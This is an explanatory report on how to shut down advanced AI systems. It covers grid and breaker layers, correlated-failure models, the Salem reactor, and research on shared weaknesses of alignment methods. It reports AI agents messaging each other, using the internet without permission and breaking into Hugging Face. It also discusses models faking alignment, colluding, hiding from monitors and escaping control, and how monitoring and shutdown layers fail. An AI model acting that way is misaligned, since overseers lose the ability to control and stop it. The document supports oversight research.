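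Plans for off-grid data centers have since grown. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) cites reports that Amazon is developing a 7.6 GW off-grid site in West Texas, about 30 miles from a roughly 2 GW off-grid site that Microsoft is developing with Chevron. *Clean energy’s role in the AI transformation* (Haq, 2026) cites figures from the data company Cleanview showing that data center developers had proposed more than 115 GW of off-grid gas plants by October 2026.

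Developers will probably build only part of this. Utility Dive cites experts who think that 80 to 90 percent of the US data centers waiting for a grid connection will never be built, partly because companies submit the same project in several places. Off-grid projects can also face delays. In New Mexico, a state official rejected a pipeline meant to supply fuel cells at a 2.5 GW campus for Oracle and OpenAI, which could delay the project for years.

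An off-grid site has no utility breaker to open. Its power plant, batteries and emergency generators may all belong to the data center's operator or its contractors, so the grid layer is effectively part of the facility layer. The site may also have more than one power source to disconnect. Axios reports that when the gas turbines failed at a small off-grid data center in Virginia in July 2026, the site ran on backup diesel generators for the 24 hours the turbines were out.

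### Effects on the grid and other customers

The generators on a power grid turn in step, at a speed that keeps the frequency near 60 cycles a second in North America. If a large customer suddenly disconnects, the generators briefly produce more power than is being used and speed up, which raises the frequency. Voltage also rises, because less current is flowing through the lines. If frequency or voltage rises too far, it can damage equipment or cause other customers' protective devices to disconnect them from the grid.

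Grid operators have long prepared for the sudden loss of a power plant, but NERC notes that they have not planned for losing so much demand at once. In July 2024, the frequency rose to only 60.047 cycles a second and settled in about four minutes. Voltage rose to 7 percent above normal, and operators had to disconnect equipment that was holding it up. After the larger event in 2026, PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes, compared with the 30 minutes that NERC allows.

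Disconnecting one large AI site on order would probably be manageable by comparison. A 1 GW data center uses about two-thirds as much power as the grid lost in July 2024, and the utility could warn the grid operator or reduce the supply in stages. The risk would be greater on a weaker grid, or if officials cut off many sites at once because they didn't know which one was running the AI.

Reconnection needs the same care, because demand can jump faster than power plants can respond if several data centers return together. NERC reported no significant trouble in 2024 but recommends that utilities agree with large customers on how fast they may reconnect. Reconnection speed also depends on equipment, since some battery systems return to the grid within moments of the voltage recovering, while others stay disconnected until someone switches them back.

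New standards may make both steps more orderly. In July 2026, FERC told NERC to submit the first mandatory rules for large computing sites by the end of the year. Rules on staying connected through brief disturbances should follow in 2027. They are meant to prevent accidental disconnections and would not give anyone new authority to order a deliberate one.

If the generators work, the AI keeps running and other organizations with servers in the building may notice nothing. If the power fails, those organizations lose service too, as in any building-wide cut.

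### The case for energy as a separate layer

Advocates of using energy infrastructure for AI safety argue that large electricity connections are hard to hide or move. People can copy a model's weights over a network and smuggle chips across a border, but a site that uses hundreds of megawatts needs land, transformers, a substation and usually long negotiations with a utility. The utility's breaker is also separate from the AI developer's systems, so an outage in the developer's control plane or a flaw in its chips would not normally affect the breaker.

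The connection process could also give officials information before an emergency. Hydro-Québec, the utility that supplies most of Quebec, already has a separate rate for cryptocurrency mining, which requires it to distinguish mining from other computing. Utilities could similarly ask whether a new data center will run advanced AI and whether it has an emergency shutdown procedure. NERC's draft criteria, as Savalia describes them, would register many computing sites that draw 20 MW or more. Such a list would help officials find buildings, but they would still need to know which models were running there.

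Colgan and colleagues call cutting power from the grid "at best a weak backstop." Backup power keeps a data center running for hours or days, and a grid cutoff doesn't affect off-grid sites or copies of the AI system in other countries. Utilities also have a commercial reason to hesitate, since a large data center may be one of their biggest customers.

Both sides can be right, because a grid cut can fail independently of the other layers and still fail most of the time. Suppose the other layers all fail in 10 out of 100 emergencies, and a grid cut would work in one-fifth of those cases, whatever had gone wrong elsewhere. Adding the grid cut would reduce the failures from 10 to 8. That is worth having if it costs little, but it doesn't justify neglecting the other layers. The information utilities could collect may be more useful than the switch, because it would also help people carry out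 a stop inside the building.

### Performance as a shutdown layer

The grid layer is *reliable* for disconnecting the site but not for stopping the AI. Utilities open breakers every day, but the Virginia events show that backup power usually keeps the servers running.

Getting legal authority to cut the power could take longer than the emergency allows. Once the utility has a valid order and knows which breakers to open, it can disconnect the site within minutes, or sooner by remote control. The servers may then run on backup generators until the fuel runs out.

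The grid connection is easy to restore, so *reversibility* is good. If backup power kept the servers running, operators can switch back to the grid without restarting any of them. If it didn't, recovery is as slow as after any other abrupt power cut, and operators have to coordinate the return of their demand with the utility.

*Tamper resistance* is better than for software controls on the same site, because an AI with full access to its data center would still have to break into a separate company's systems to stop the utility from acting. But utilities' control systems are also computer networks. In December 2015, attackers took over the controls of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. Crews restored power within hours by driving to substations and closing the breakers by hand. In the Brown scenario, the agent already has unauthorized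 access to utilities, so sending a crew to the substation may be a safer way to disconnect the data center than sending a command from the control room.

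## Why several layers can fail together

Suppose each of the four shutdown layers fails in 10 percent of emergencies. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all four fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. This calculation is the main argument for defense in depth.

Dung and Mai (2025) give a more extreme example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail in one case in ten billion. But if they always fail on the same occasions, all ten will fail 10% of the time, so they protect no better than a single safeguard.

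Most real safeguards fall between these extremes. Two simple models show how quickly the benefit of extra layers can shrink. Their percentages are illustrative because no published study measures how often AI shutdown layers fail together.

### One cause that disables every layer

Reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model, which divides each safeguard's failures into those that affect it alone and those in which a single cause disables every safeguard at once. β (beta) is the fraction of the safeguard's failures that are of the second kind.

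Suppose again that each layer fails in 10 percent of emergencies, and that a tenth of those failures have a shared cause, so β is 0.1. The shared cause then disables all four layers in 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1 percent, of emergencies. Each layer also fails on its own in another 9 percent, so the chance of four separate failures in the same emergency is 0.09<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.00007. The total is about 0.0101, so all four layers fail in roughly 1 percent of emergencies, about 100 times the figure for independent layers.

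For *n* layers that each fail with probability *p*, the joint failure rate is approximately β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The first term doesn't depend on *n*, so adding layers cannot bring the rate below β*p*. In this example, a fifth layer would have almost no effect, whereas halving β would roughly halve the joint failure rate. Once a few layers are in place, engineers gain more by removing a shared cause, such as a login service that two layers use, than by adding another layer with the same dependency.

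### Incidents that are hard for every layer

Layers can also fail together even when they share no component. In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee published a model of this effect in software. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others, whoever writes the program, so programs written separately tend to fail on the same inputs. Emergencies can also differ in difficulty, so separate shutdown layers may fail in the same ones.

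Suppose 90 percent of incidents are easy, and each layer fails in 2 percent of them. The other 10 percent are hard, and each layer fails in 82 percent of those. A layer's average failure rate is (0.9 × 0.02) + (0.1 × 0.82) = 0.018 + 0.082 = 0.1. This is the same 10 percent as before, so nobody could tell the difference from one layer's overall record.

Suppose also that, within each kind of incident, the layers fail independently. The chance that all four fail is then:

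(0.9 × 0.02<sup>4</sup>) + (0.1 × 0.82<sup>4</sup>) ≈ 0.0000001 + 0.0452 ≈ 4.5 percent

Almost all of that comes from the hard incidents. The joint failure rate is about 450 times what independence would predict, and it falls slowly as layers are added:

| Number of layers | Independent failures | One shared cause | Some incidents hard for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 6.8% |
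| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 4.5% |

In this model, the failure of one layer is evidence that the others are more likely to fail. Before an incident, each layer has a 10 percent chance of failing. Once one has failed, there is an 82 percent chance that the incident is a hard one, and the next layer's chance of failing rises to 68 percent. Operators who lose their software controls should therefore not assume that the other layers are as reliable as usual.

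The Eckhardt–Lee model describes an adversary better than the beta-factor model does. In the beta-factor model, a shared cause occurs by chance, and engineers can often find it by tracing cables and software dependencies. An adversary looks for conditions in which the safeguards work badly, and may find a different weakness in each safeguard. An adversary may also make hard incidents more common. If hard incidents rose from 10 to 30 percent of the total, the joint failure rate would triple to about 13.6 percent without any change in the equipment.

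Routine drills could miss this problem. If operators practiced only on easy incidents, they would find that each layer failed 2 percent of the time. If they then multiplied those rates, they would conclude that all four layers fail together about once in six million incidents, when the true rate is 4.5 percent.

The example assumes that all four layers tend to fail in the same incidents, which may be too pessimistic. If one layer instead failed in 10 percent of incidents of either kind, the joint failure rate would drop from 4.5 to about 0.55 percent, even though that layer is no more reliable on average than the one it replaced.

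### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known test of independent failure comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of the same program, and a voting program accepts the majority answer. Supporters hoped that the versions would contain different mistakes and so rarely fail on the same input.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write a program for a simple antimissile system. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had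 to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that the testing would not filter out the same mistakes from every program.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million new test cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. The students' programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed in less than 1 percent of cases.

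But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson's statistical test gave a score of 100.51, and any score above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically sound but gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounded the numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The shared failures occurred at more than one campus, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several mistakes that others also made. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which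 parts had been hardest, the answers were "surprisingly similar", which fits the idea that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone.

Having several versions still helped. An average program failed about 700 times in a million tests, while a group of three that decided by majority vote failed about 40 times. If failures had been independent, such a group would have failed about once.

A shutdown needs only one layer to work, not a majority, so the closest comparison is how often all four programs in a group fail together. Knight and Leveson's published counts imply that four programs chosen at random would all fail on the same test about once in 11 million tests. Raising the average failure rate to the fourth power gives about once in four trillion. The four programs together were thousands of times safer than one, but this calculation overstated their safety by a factor of several hundred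 thousand.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. They argued that students working on a class project had used a casual method with too little testing, on a problem too small to allow much variety. They said that a rigorous process would have removed most of the mistakes before the programs went into use, and that their own experiments had produced different results.

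Knight and Leveson answered these points in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, about five years after the first results appeared. Their programs had lower failure rates than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. The students had already tested their programs themselves before the 200 tests, which were a condition of entry to the experiment. The UCLA team had counted identical mistakes in the code, but what matters for a voting system is whether programs fail on the same input, which different mistakes can also cause. Knight and Leveson found no evidence that the UCLA study had tested independence.

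Knight and Leveson also pointed to a separate NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities. The group that ran it included one of the critics. According to Knight and Leveson, the group's paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, reached the same conclusion they had.

The reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence. The critics could still be right that a stricter process would reduce joint failures, but nobody had shown this in a controlled experiment. Knight and Leveson objected to safety calculations that assume independence because, as they note in the reply, Eckhardt and Lee had shown that even a little correlation removes much of the expected benefit. Knight and Leveson never claimed that N-version programming was useless, and they wrote in their 1986 paper that their result applies to one small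 program and might not extend to others.

According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), interest in the method has revived because language models make it cheap to write many versions of a program. Versions written by the same model, or by models trained on similar code, could well share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

### The Salem reactor

In February 1983, the automatic shutdown system at Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey failed twice in four days. Electrical power held the reactor's control rods above the core. To stop the nuclear reaction, the system had to open a circuit breaker and cut the power so the rods would drop. The designers had put two breakers in series so that opening either would be enough.

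The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) analysis *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012* describes both failures. On February 22, with the reactor at 20 percent power, the water level in a steam generator fell too low and the automatic system signaled a shutdown, but neither breaker opened. Operators had seen the level dropping and shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds later. Because the reactor had stopped, nobody noticed that the automatic system had failed, and staff restarted the plant. On February 25 both breakers failed in the same way, and operators took 25 seconds to stop the reactor.

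The manual command worked because it used a second mechanism. Each breaker had both an undervoltage release and a shunt trip, the two devices that can also open breakers in a data center's emergency power off system. The automatic system used only the undervoltage release, which protects against a broken wire but not against a latch too stiff to move. The manual switch used both devices, so the shunt trip opened the breakers when the undervoltage latches stuck.

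The two latches were identical parts with the same history. NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983) lists dirt, wear and lack of lubrication among the likely causes. Staff had done no preventive maintenance on the breakers since installing them. In January 1983, after a breaker stuck at the plant's other reactor, workers cleaned and lubricated the latches on all of Unit 1's shutdown breakers. The work orders described the job as not safety related, so it received no quality review. The NRC suspected that improper lubrication had caused corrosion, which would mean that a single maintenance job had damaged both safeguards.

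Testing didn't reveal the problem. Staff tested the undervoltage release on one breaker each month, alternating between the two, so each was tested every two months. They also operated the breakers every week, but with the shunt trip, which the automatic system didn't use. Both breakers had worked properly on February 20, two days before the first failure. According to NRC's *Issue 75*, the agency had told plant owners about closely related breaker problems in 1977, 1979 and 1981.

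Neither failure damaged the reactor. The NRC still fined the plant's owners $850,000, its largest fine up to then, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*.

The operators' success is limited evidence that people can make up for failed equipment, because the reactor was at low power and the operators were already standing at the right control panel. The NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule*, a 2003 review, cites calculations that pressure in a reactor of Salem's type could pass a critical limit within 100 seconds if nobody acted. When the NRC was writing its new rule, its staff thought that safety plans should not rely on operators during the first ten minutes.

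### The rule on diverse equipment

The NRC was already worried about joint failures before Salem. A 1978 NRC staff report discussed adding a second shutdown system of a different design, but said no one had proposed a fully acceptable one. The agency published alternative draft rules in 1981. Most of the 39 public comments came from electric utilities, and the most common comment was that no rule was needed.

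Salem weakened that position. *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram (ATWS)*, a July 1983 NRC staff paper submitted by Minogue (1983), set out the case for and against new equipment. It said that existing shutdown systems might give adequate protection against "multiple random independent failures" but were "susceptible to common mode failures", which affect several parts in the same way. It estimated that the new requirements would cost the industry about $525 million.

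The NRC issued the final rule, 10 CFR 50.62, in June 1984. "Scram" is the industry's word for a rapid shutdown, and an "anticipated transient without scram" is a foreseeable disturbance during which the automatic shutdown fails. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, the rule requires different equipment for different reactors:

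| Reactor type | Equipment that must differ from the main shutdown system |
|---|---|
| All pressurized water reactors, including Salem's | Automatic controls that start backup cooling water and stop the turbine |
| Pressurized water reactors made by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox | A second shutdown system as well |
| Boiling water reactors | A second way of inserting the control rods, plus automatic controls that stop the recirculation pumps |

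The rule didn't require a second shutdown system at Salem, where the danger had become obvious, because Westinghouse made its reactor. The staff had proposed requiring one for Westinghouse reactors too. According to the 2003 review, these reactors can generally release more pressure and so tolerate a failed shutdown better. The NRC separately required Westinghouse plants to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip. This gave them a second way to open the same breakers, which would overcome a stuck latch but not contacts that had welded shut.

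The review found no total failure of a reactor's shutdown system between 1984 and the review's completion. This is encouraging, but joint failures are so rare that it doesn't settle how reliable the systems are. Using models, the NRC estimated the chance of failure per demand at between about 2 and 57 in a million, and said narrowing the range would take many more years of operation.

Two other findings from nuclear plants could apply to AI shutdown. Plants reduced their automatic shutdowns from about four per reactor per year in 1983 to one every two years after 1997, which by itself cut the risk of a failed shutdown by nearly a factor of ten. Preventing incidents that require an emergency stop can therefore be as valuable as improving the stop. The new equipment also caused fewer accidental shutdowns than the NRC had expected, so a well-designed second switch need not cause constant disruption.

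### Redundancy and diversity

Salem had *redundancy*, meaning more than one piece of equipment for the same job, but its automatic system lacked *diversity*, meaning equipment that does the same job in a different way. Redundancy protects against random faults, such as one coil burning out, but offers little protection against a bad design, a neglected maintenance schedule or a mistake in the instructions, because these affect every copy. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

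Two American reactor design criteria quoted by the NRC require enough redundancy to survive any single failure and, as far as is practical, diversity "in component design and principles of operation."

Different equipment can fail for the same reason. The 27 student programs varied in structure, length and method but still failed on the same inputs. Engineers therefore have to ask what would make each safeguard fail, not just whether the safeguards look different. Two of an AI operator's software controls could come from different companies and run on different machines, yet both fail if the network goes down. The difference between a remote command and a hand-operated breaker matters more, because the breaker doesn't need the network. But someone still has to decide to use either one.

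Diversity also has drawbacks. Staff have to learn and maintain more kinds of equipment, and designers need a rule for what happens when two systems disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two separately written programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. This rule works because stopping the trains is nearly always safe, so it would be harder to apply to an AI system that a hospital relies on.

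### Separation and testing

Nuclear plants keep the system that shuts down the reactor separate from the systems that run it day to day. A fault in a control system may cause an emergency, and if the shutdown system relied on the same sensors or computers, that fault could disable it too. Separation also lets engineers keep the shutdown system simple and change it rarely, while they update the control systems often.

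By this standard, a software stop that goes through the control plane isn't separate, because the control plane also runs the model, as OpenAI's lockout of December 2024 showed. A hard-wired emergency power-off control is closer to the nuclear arrangement.

Safety equipment needs regular testing because it is idle most of the time. When an ordinary control fails, someone usually notices quickly, but a shutdown breaker can be stuck for months before anyone needs it. Suppose a breaker develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average. With yearly tests, the fault lasts about six months before anyone finds it, so the breaker is out of order about 5 percent of the time. With monthly tests, the figure falls to about 0.4 percent.

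Those figures hold only if the test would find the fault. At Salem, the weekly exercise could not have found the stuck latches because it used a different mechanism. After the failures, the NRC required plants to test each way of opening the breakers separately, because a working shunt trip can hide a broken undervoltage release, and staff may think they have two safeguards when they have one. Testing can also do harm. The NRC thought that frequent operation had worn down Salem's latches.

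For AI shutdown, the equivalent would be to test each layer with the others unavailable, because a drill in which the software stop works does not test the breakers that back it up.

### Shared weaknesses in AI alignment methods

Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, and Mai, a researcher at the University of Bonn, apply this reasoning to AI alignment. Companies increasingly plan to combine several alignment methods as defense in depth. Dung and Mai ask whether these methods would fail under the same conditions, a question they believe no one had examined systematically.

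One theoretical comparison covers seven methods and seven conditions that might defeat them. In one condition, an AI learns early in its training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals. In another, several AIs collude. In a third, checking an AI's work is about as hard as doing it, so human or AI reviewers can't give reliable feedback. The comparison is based on published research about each method and includes no experiments.

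The cheapest methods have the most weaknesses in common. Dung and Mai find that training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one share five of the seven weaknesses. All three fit into the usual process for training language models and depend on feedback that is good enough to learn from. Using them together may therefore add much less safety than one would expect from three methods.

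Other methods have different weaknesses. In "debate", two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. If it works, it could expose an AI that is only pretending to be aligned, but it would fail if the debaters colluded. Representation engineering, which alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Dung and Mai consider the two a promising pair, although nobody has shown that debate works in practice. Two further methods avoid most of the weaknesses but would make AI systems much more expensive or less capable, so companies have little reason to adopt them. Six of the seven methods are vulnerable to the same failure, in which a model behaves well in training but applies what it learned dangerously in new situations.

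Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain", and it has some inconsistencies. For instance, they mark iterated amplification, one of the expensive methods, as safe from deception and collusion in their table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. More fundamentally, they record only whether a condition could defeat a method, not how likely it is to do so. A weakness shared by two methods might defeat one nearly always and the other only occasionally.

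### Applying this to shutdown

Dung and Mai exclude monitoring and other safeguards that act after training, so their results don't directly cover the four shutdown layers. The layers also differ more than most training methods do, which is a reason to expect less overlap in how they fail. A login check and a circuit breaker, for example, have less in common than two ways of giving a model feedback. But most of the layers depend on people first detecting the problem and deciding to act.

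Their conclusion about priorities does carry over. They argue that a safeguard with unusual weaknesses can be worth more than a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest. In the earlier example of easy and hard incidents, replacing one of the four layers with one that fails half the time, whatever the incident, lowers the joint failure rate from 4.5 to 2.8 percent, even though the new layer is five times as likely to fail on average. This is the best argument for keeping a weak layer such as the grid, provided that its failures are unrelated to those of the other layers.

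Measuring whether the layers' failures are unrelated would be very difficult. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independent failure in software that must almost never fail. Shutdown layers need not meet so strict a standard, but testing them would still take many trials. To be 95 percent confident that all four layers fail together less than once in 10,000 emergencies, engineers would need about 30,000 realistic trials without a joint failure. The trials would also have to include hard incidents as often as they occur in reality, which nobody knows.

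## What the four layers share: detection, decisions, credentials and staff

Before anyone can use a switch, people have to notice that something is wrong, find the machines involved and decide to act. The time it takes to stop an AI system is therefore a sum of four parts:

stopping time = detection + location + decision + execution

Execution is the only step of a shutdown that depends mainly on the layer. A circuit breaker opens much faster than a software command spreads through a cloud, but the alert, the search and the debate over whether to act come first in either case. If monitoring misses one incident in 20, operators will fail to stop at least that share in time, however many switches they have.

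The earlier steps can vary a little between layers. An operator can delete a job by name, but cutting the power requires knowing which building and racks hold the model, and officials may need a court order before a utility will act. Both differences delay the start of a physical shutdown.

### The July 2026 incident, step by step

Detection took most of the time when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), CyberScoop and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

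| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags the activity, but the run continues |
| July 4–5 | An internal service fails, and the security team opens an incident and revokes credentials |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the evaluations |
| July 8–13 | The main part of the attack takes place |
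| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | A security alert prompts an investigation, and OpenAI begins stopping the runs |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and says so publicly |

The first stops came eleven days after the main attack began and more than seven weeks after the first signs. If stopping the runs had then taken two and a half hours, as it did in OpenAI's September incident, that would have added about 1 percent to the eleven days, so a faster switch at any layer would have made almost no difference.

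OpenAI controlled the agents throughout and could have ended their runs in May. But the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the agents' messages or understand their significance, although another team had seen some of them weeks earlier. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals should have led to a faster response.

Locating the runs took less time but was just as awkward. On July 17 OpenAI was still treating itself as a possible victim. On July 19 it began stopping runs because they looked suspicious, and on July 20 it connected them to Hugging Face. People can therefore stop a run before they fully understand what it has done, provided they know which run to stop.

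### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since changed each of the steps before execution. It already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in the evaluations that led to the incident. It now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in training by trial and error.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes simple detectors that check every token the model produces and pass anything worrying to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams at once. If those teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company has also written clearer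 rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

If everyone meets these targets, about an hour passes before execution begins. Adding the execution times from earlier incidents and proposals gives a rough comparison:

| Type of stop | Execution | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency power off, with someone at the button | Under a second | About 1 hour |
| Forced shutdown through server firmware | Seconds | About 1 hour |
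| Software command that spreads as slowly as Google's in June 2025 | 40 minutes | About 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Grid cut at a site with a day of generator fuel | Minutes, then a day | About 25 hours |
| Refusing to renew a three-day chip license | Up to 3 days | Up to 3 days and 1 hour |

The two fastest layers differ by only seconds, too little to matter in practice, so an operator choosing between them should care more about whether each will work. The two slowest layers are slow because something keeps the chips running after the shutdown order, and better monitoring would not shorten that delay.

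The hour starts only when the monitoring detects something. OpenAI says its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitoring for this kind of behavior. Other kinds of misbehavior might take longer to detect.

The most important change is probably the new default, which is to pause when uncertain. In June, a flagged run continued because nobody decided to stop it. A chip with an expiring license has a similar default, since it stops unless someone renews the license. But staff still have to carry out the pause. Goryachev (2026) makes this point in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, about the plan OpenAI described to 31 members of Congress on September 2. OpenAI's eventual goal is a fully autonomous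 shutdown for severe cases.

Autonomous shutdown would remove most of the decision time, but it would still rely on the same monitoring and need a working connection to a working switch. In the September incident, the alert came quickly but the automatic stop failed.

### Login systems

A company's staff may use the same login service for the control plane, the server management controllers, the building-management system and the doors. If that service fails, they can lose access to several layers at once. An intruder who steals the right administrator's account can gain access to those same layers.

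OpenAI's remedy is to reduce "standing privileges", the permissions an account holds all the time, whether or not its owner needs them. An intruder who takes over an ordinary account then gets fewer permissions. But in an emergency, staff have to ask for permissions they used to have, and the system that grants them may be the one that has failed.

A break-glass account solves that problem by keeping one set of permissions permanently available. An operator that wants both remedies must therefore accept at least one exception to its rule.

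### The operator's network

On October 4, 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline around the world for almost six hours, according to ThousandEyes' *4 reasons Facebook went down so badly last week*. Facebook was not under attack.

Routine maintenance on the backbone, the network that links Facebook's data centers, triggered the outage. BTW Media's *Meta's six-hour disappearance* summarizes the company's explanation that an engineer's command meant to assess the backbone's capacity disconnected it, and that a faulty audit tool failed to block the command. Facebook's domain name (DNS) servers, which tell other computers where to find its services, then automatically withdrew from the internet.

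Facebook (2021) acknowledged that the same fault had affected many of the internal tools its engineers needed to diagnose the problem. The company had to send people to the data centers. Engadget quotes Santosh Janardhan, the executive responsible for infrastructure, as saying that the buildings are hard to enter and the equipment inside is hard to modify, even with physical access. Both are deliberate security measures. Bisnow adds that the outage affected the keycard system, and Communications of the ACM cites news reports that engineers could not get into the buildings at all. The evidence for the security measures is stronger than the evidence for these last two claims because it comes from the company itself.

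Someone trying to shut down an AI model in those buildings would have had trouble with three of the four layers. The software tools were unreachable, and so was the out-of-band network, a separate emergency connection of the kind operators use to reach server firmware. A person could still have cut the power by hand, but only after getting inside. The utility's breakers were outside Facebook's network and would have been unaffected.

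Operators normally use an out-of-band network when the main one fails, but Facebook's out-of-band network failed too. In *FB Outage AAR I* (2021), a mailing-list discussion among network engineers, one participant guessed that staff may have needed the company's DNS servers, which had just gone offline, to look up the addresses of the emergency equipment. If so, both networks depended on the same DNS servers. An operator can find this kind of dependency by disconnecting the main network and trying to use the other one.

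Ogg (2021), in the same discussion, argued that the tools controlling access to a building should not share a network with the service running inside it. BTW Media also recommends separate emergency access for employees. But separate door controls need their own list of authorized people, which someone has to keep current. And if the doors open easily when the network is down, an intruder could get in by taking down the network first.

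Since July, OpenAI has changed its research networks so that a compromised program can't reach the internet or other internal networks on its own. This makes a fault in one place less likely to spread to the shutdown controls, but it offers less protection against an intruder who compromises two or more programs in turn.

### Suppliers

A developer that rents its computing may rely on one cloud company for the control plane, the server firmware and the building. The software, firmware and facility layers then all depend on that company's staff, networks and willingness to help. If the company doesn't respond, the developer may be unable to use any of the three to shut a system down.

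Using several suppliers protects against one of them failing, but makes it harder to locate everything that must be shut down. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, an essay written soon after OpenAI's board briefly fired Sam Altman in November 2023, imagines an engineer who has to shut down GPT-4. The engineer would have to turn off ChatGPT and several programming interfaces, perhaps dozens of separate systems around the world. Microsoft would also have to act, because it ran its own GPT-4 service. Both companies probably also had experimental copies, with no systematic list of them.

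Smaller suppliers can also create a shared weakness. Many research programs at one company may all use the same outside product for an everyday task such as installing software, and a flaw in that product exposes all of them. OpenAI says it has removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environment since July. It can remove services that are only a convenience, but it could hardly do without its cloud provider or its chips.

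### The same few people

During the Facebook outage, the people with physical access to the equipment were not the people who knew how to log in to it and what to do, according to an insider's account relayed by Bisnow. Bisnow also reports that data centers are short of workers, particularly far from the industry's main hubs.

An AI shutdown would face the same difficulty, because someone who understands the model has to tell someone in the building which racks to turn off, perhaps while the company's phones and chat services are down. If the software stop and the power cut depend on one engineer who knows where the model runs, that engineer's absence delays both.

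Practice is the usual remedy. In *Facebook*, Miller quotes Janardhan promising stronger testing and drills. But Facebook had also held drills before the outage, and BTW Media advises rehearsing the loss of the whole backbone. A drill prepares staff for the failure its planners thought of, and the planners may also assume that the right people will be awake and near a desk.

OpenAI's rule reduces one version of this problem, in which several serious alerts arrive in the same half hour and the same teams may not have time to investigate them all. Because the default is to pause, a lack of time should lead to unnecessary pauses rather than missed incidents, as long as somebody is free to carry out the pauses.

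Staff can also undo a stop by mistake. In 2016, Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay 16 hours after releasing it, because users had taught it to post offensive messages. Second Thoughts recounts that about a week later Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require companies to maintain the ability to do four things:

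- stop inference
- end users' access to the model
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the model down

The requirement would apply to models trained with more than $100 million worth of computing at cloud prices. It would apply only if the company offers the model to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. First the Secretary would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

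- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction
- it does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it escapes control, which includes pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended

The response has to be proportionate to the incident. The company must confirm that it has complied, and the department must then check by audit, inspection or similar means.

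A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. This puts speed ahead of the company's interests, which makes sense if the danger is real, but a mistaken order harms the company and its customers until somebody reverses it.

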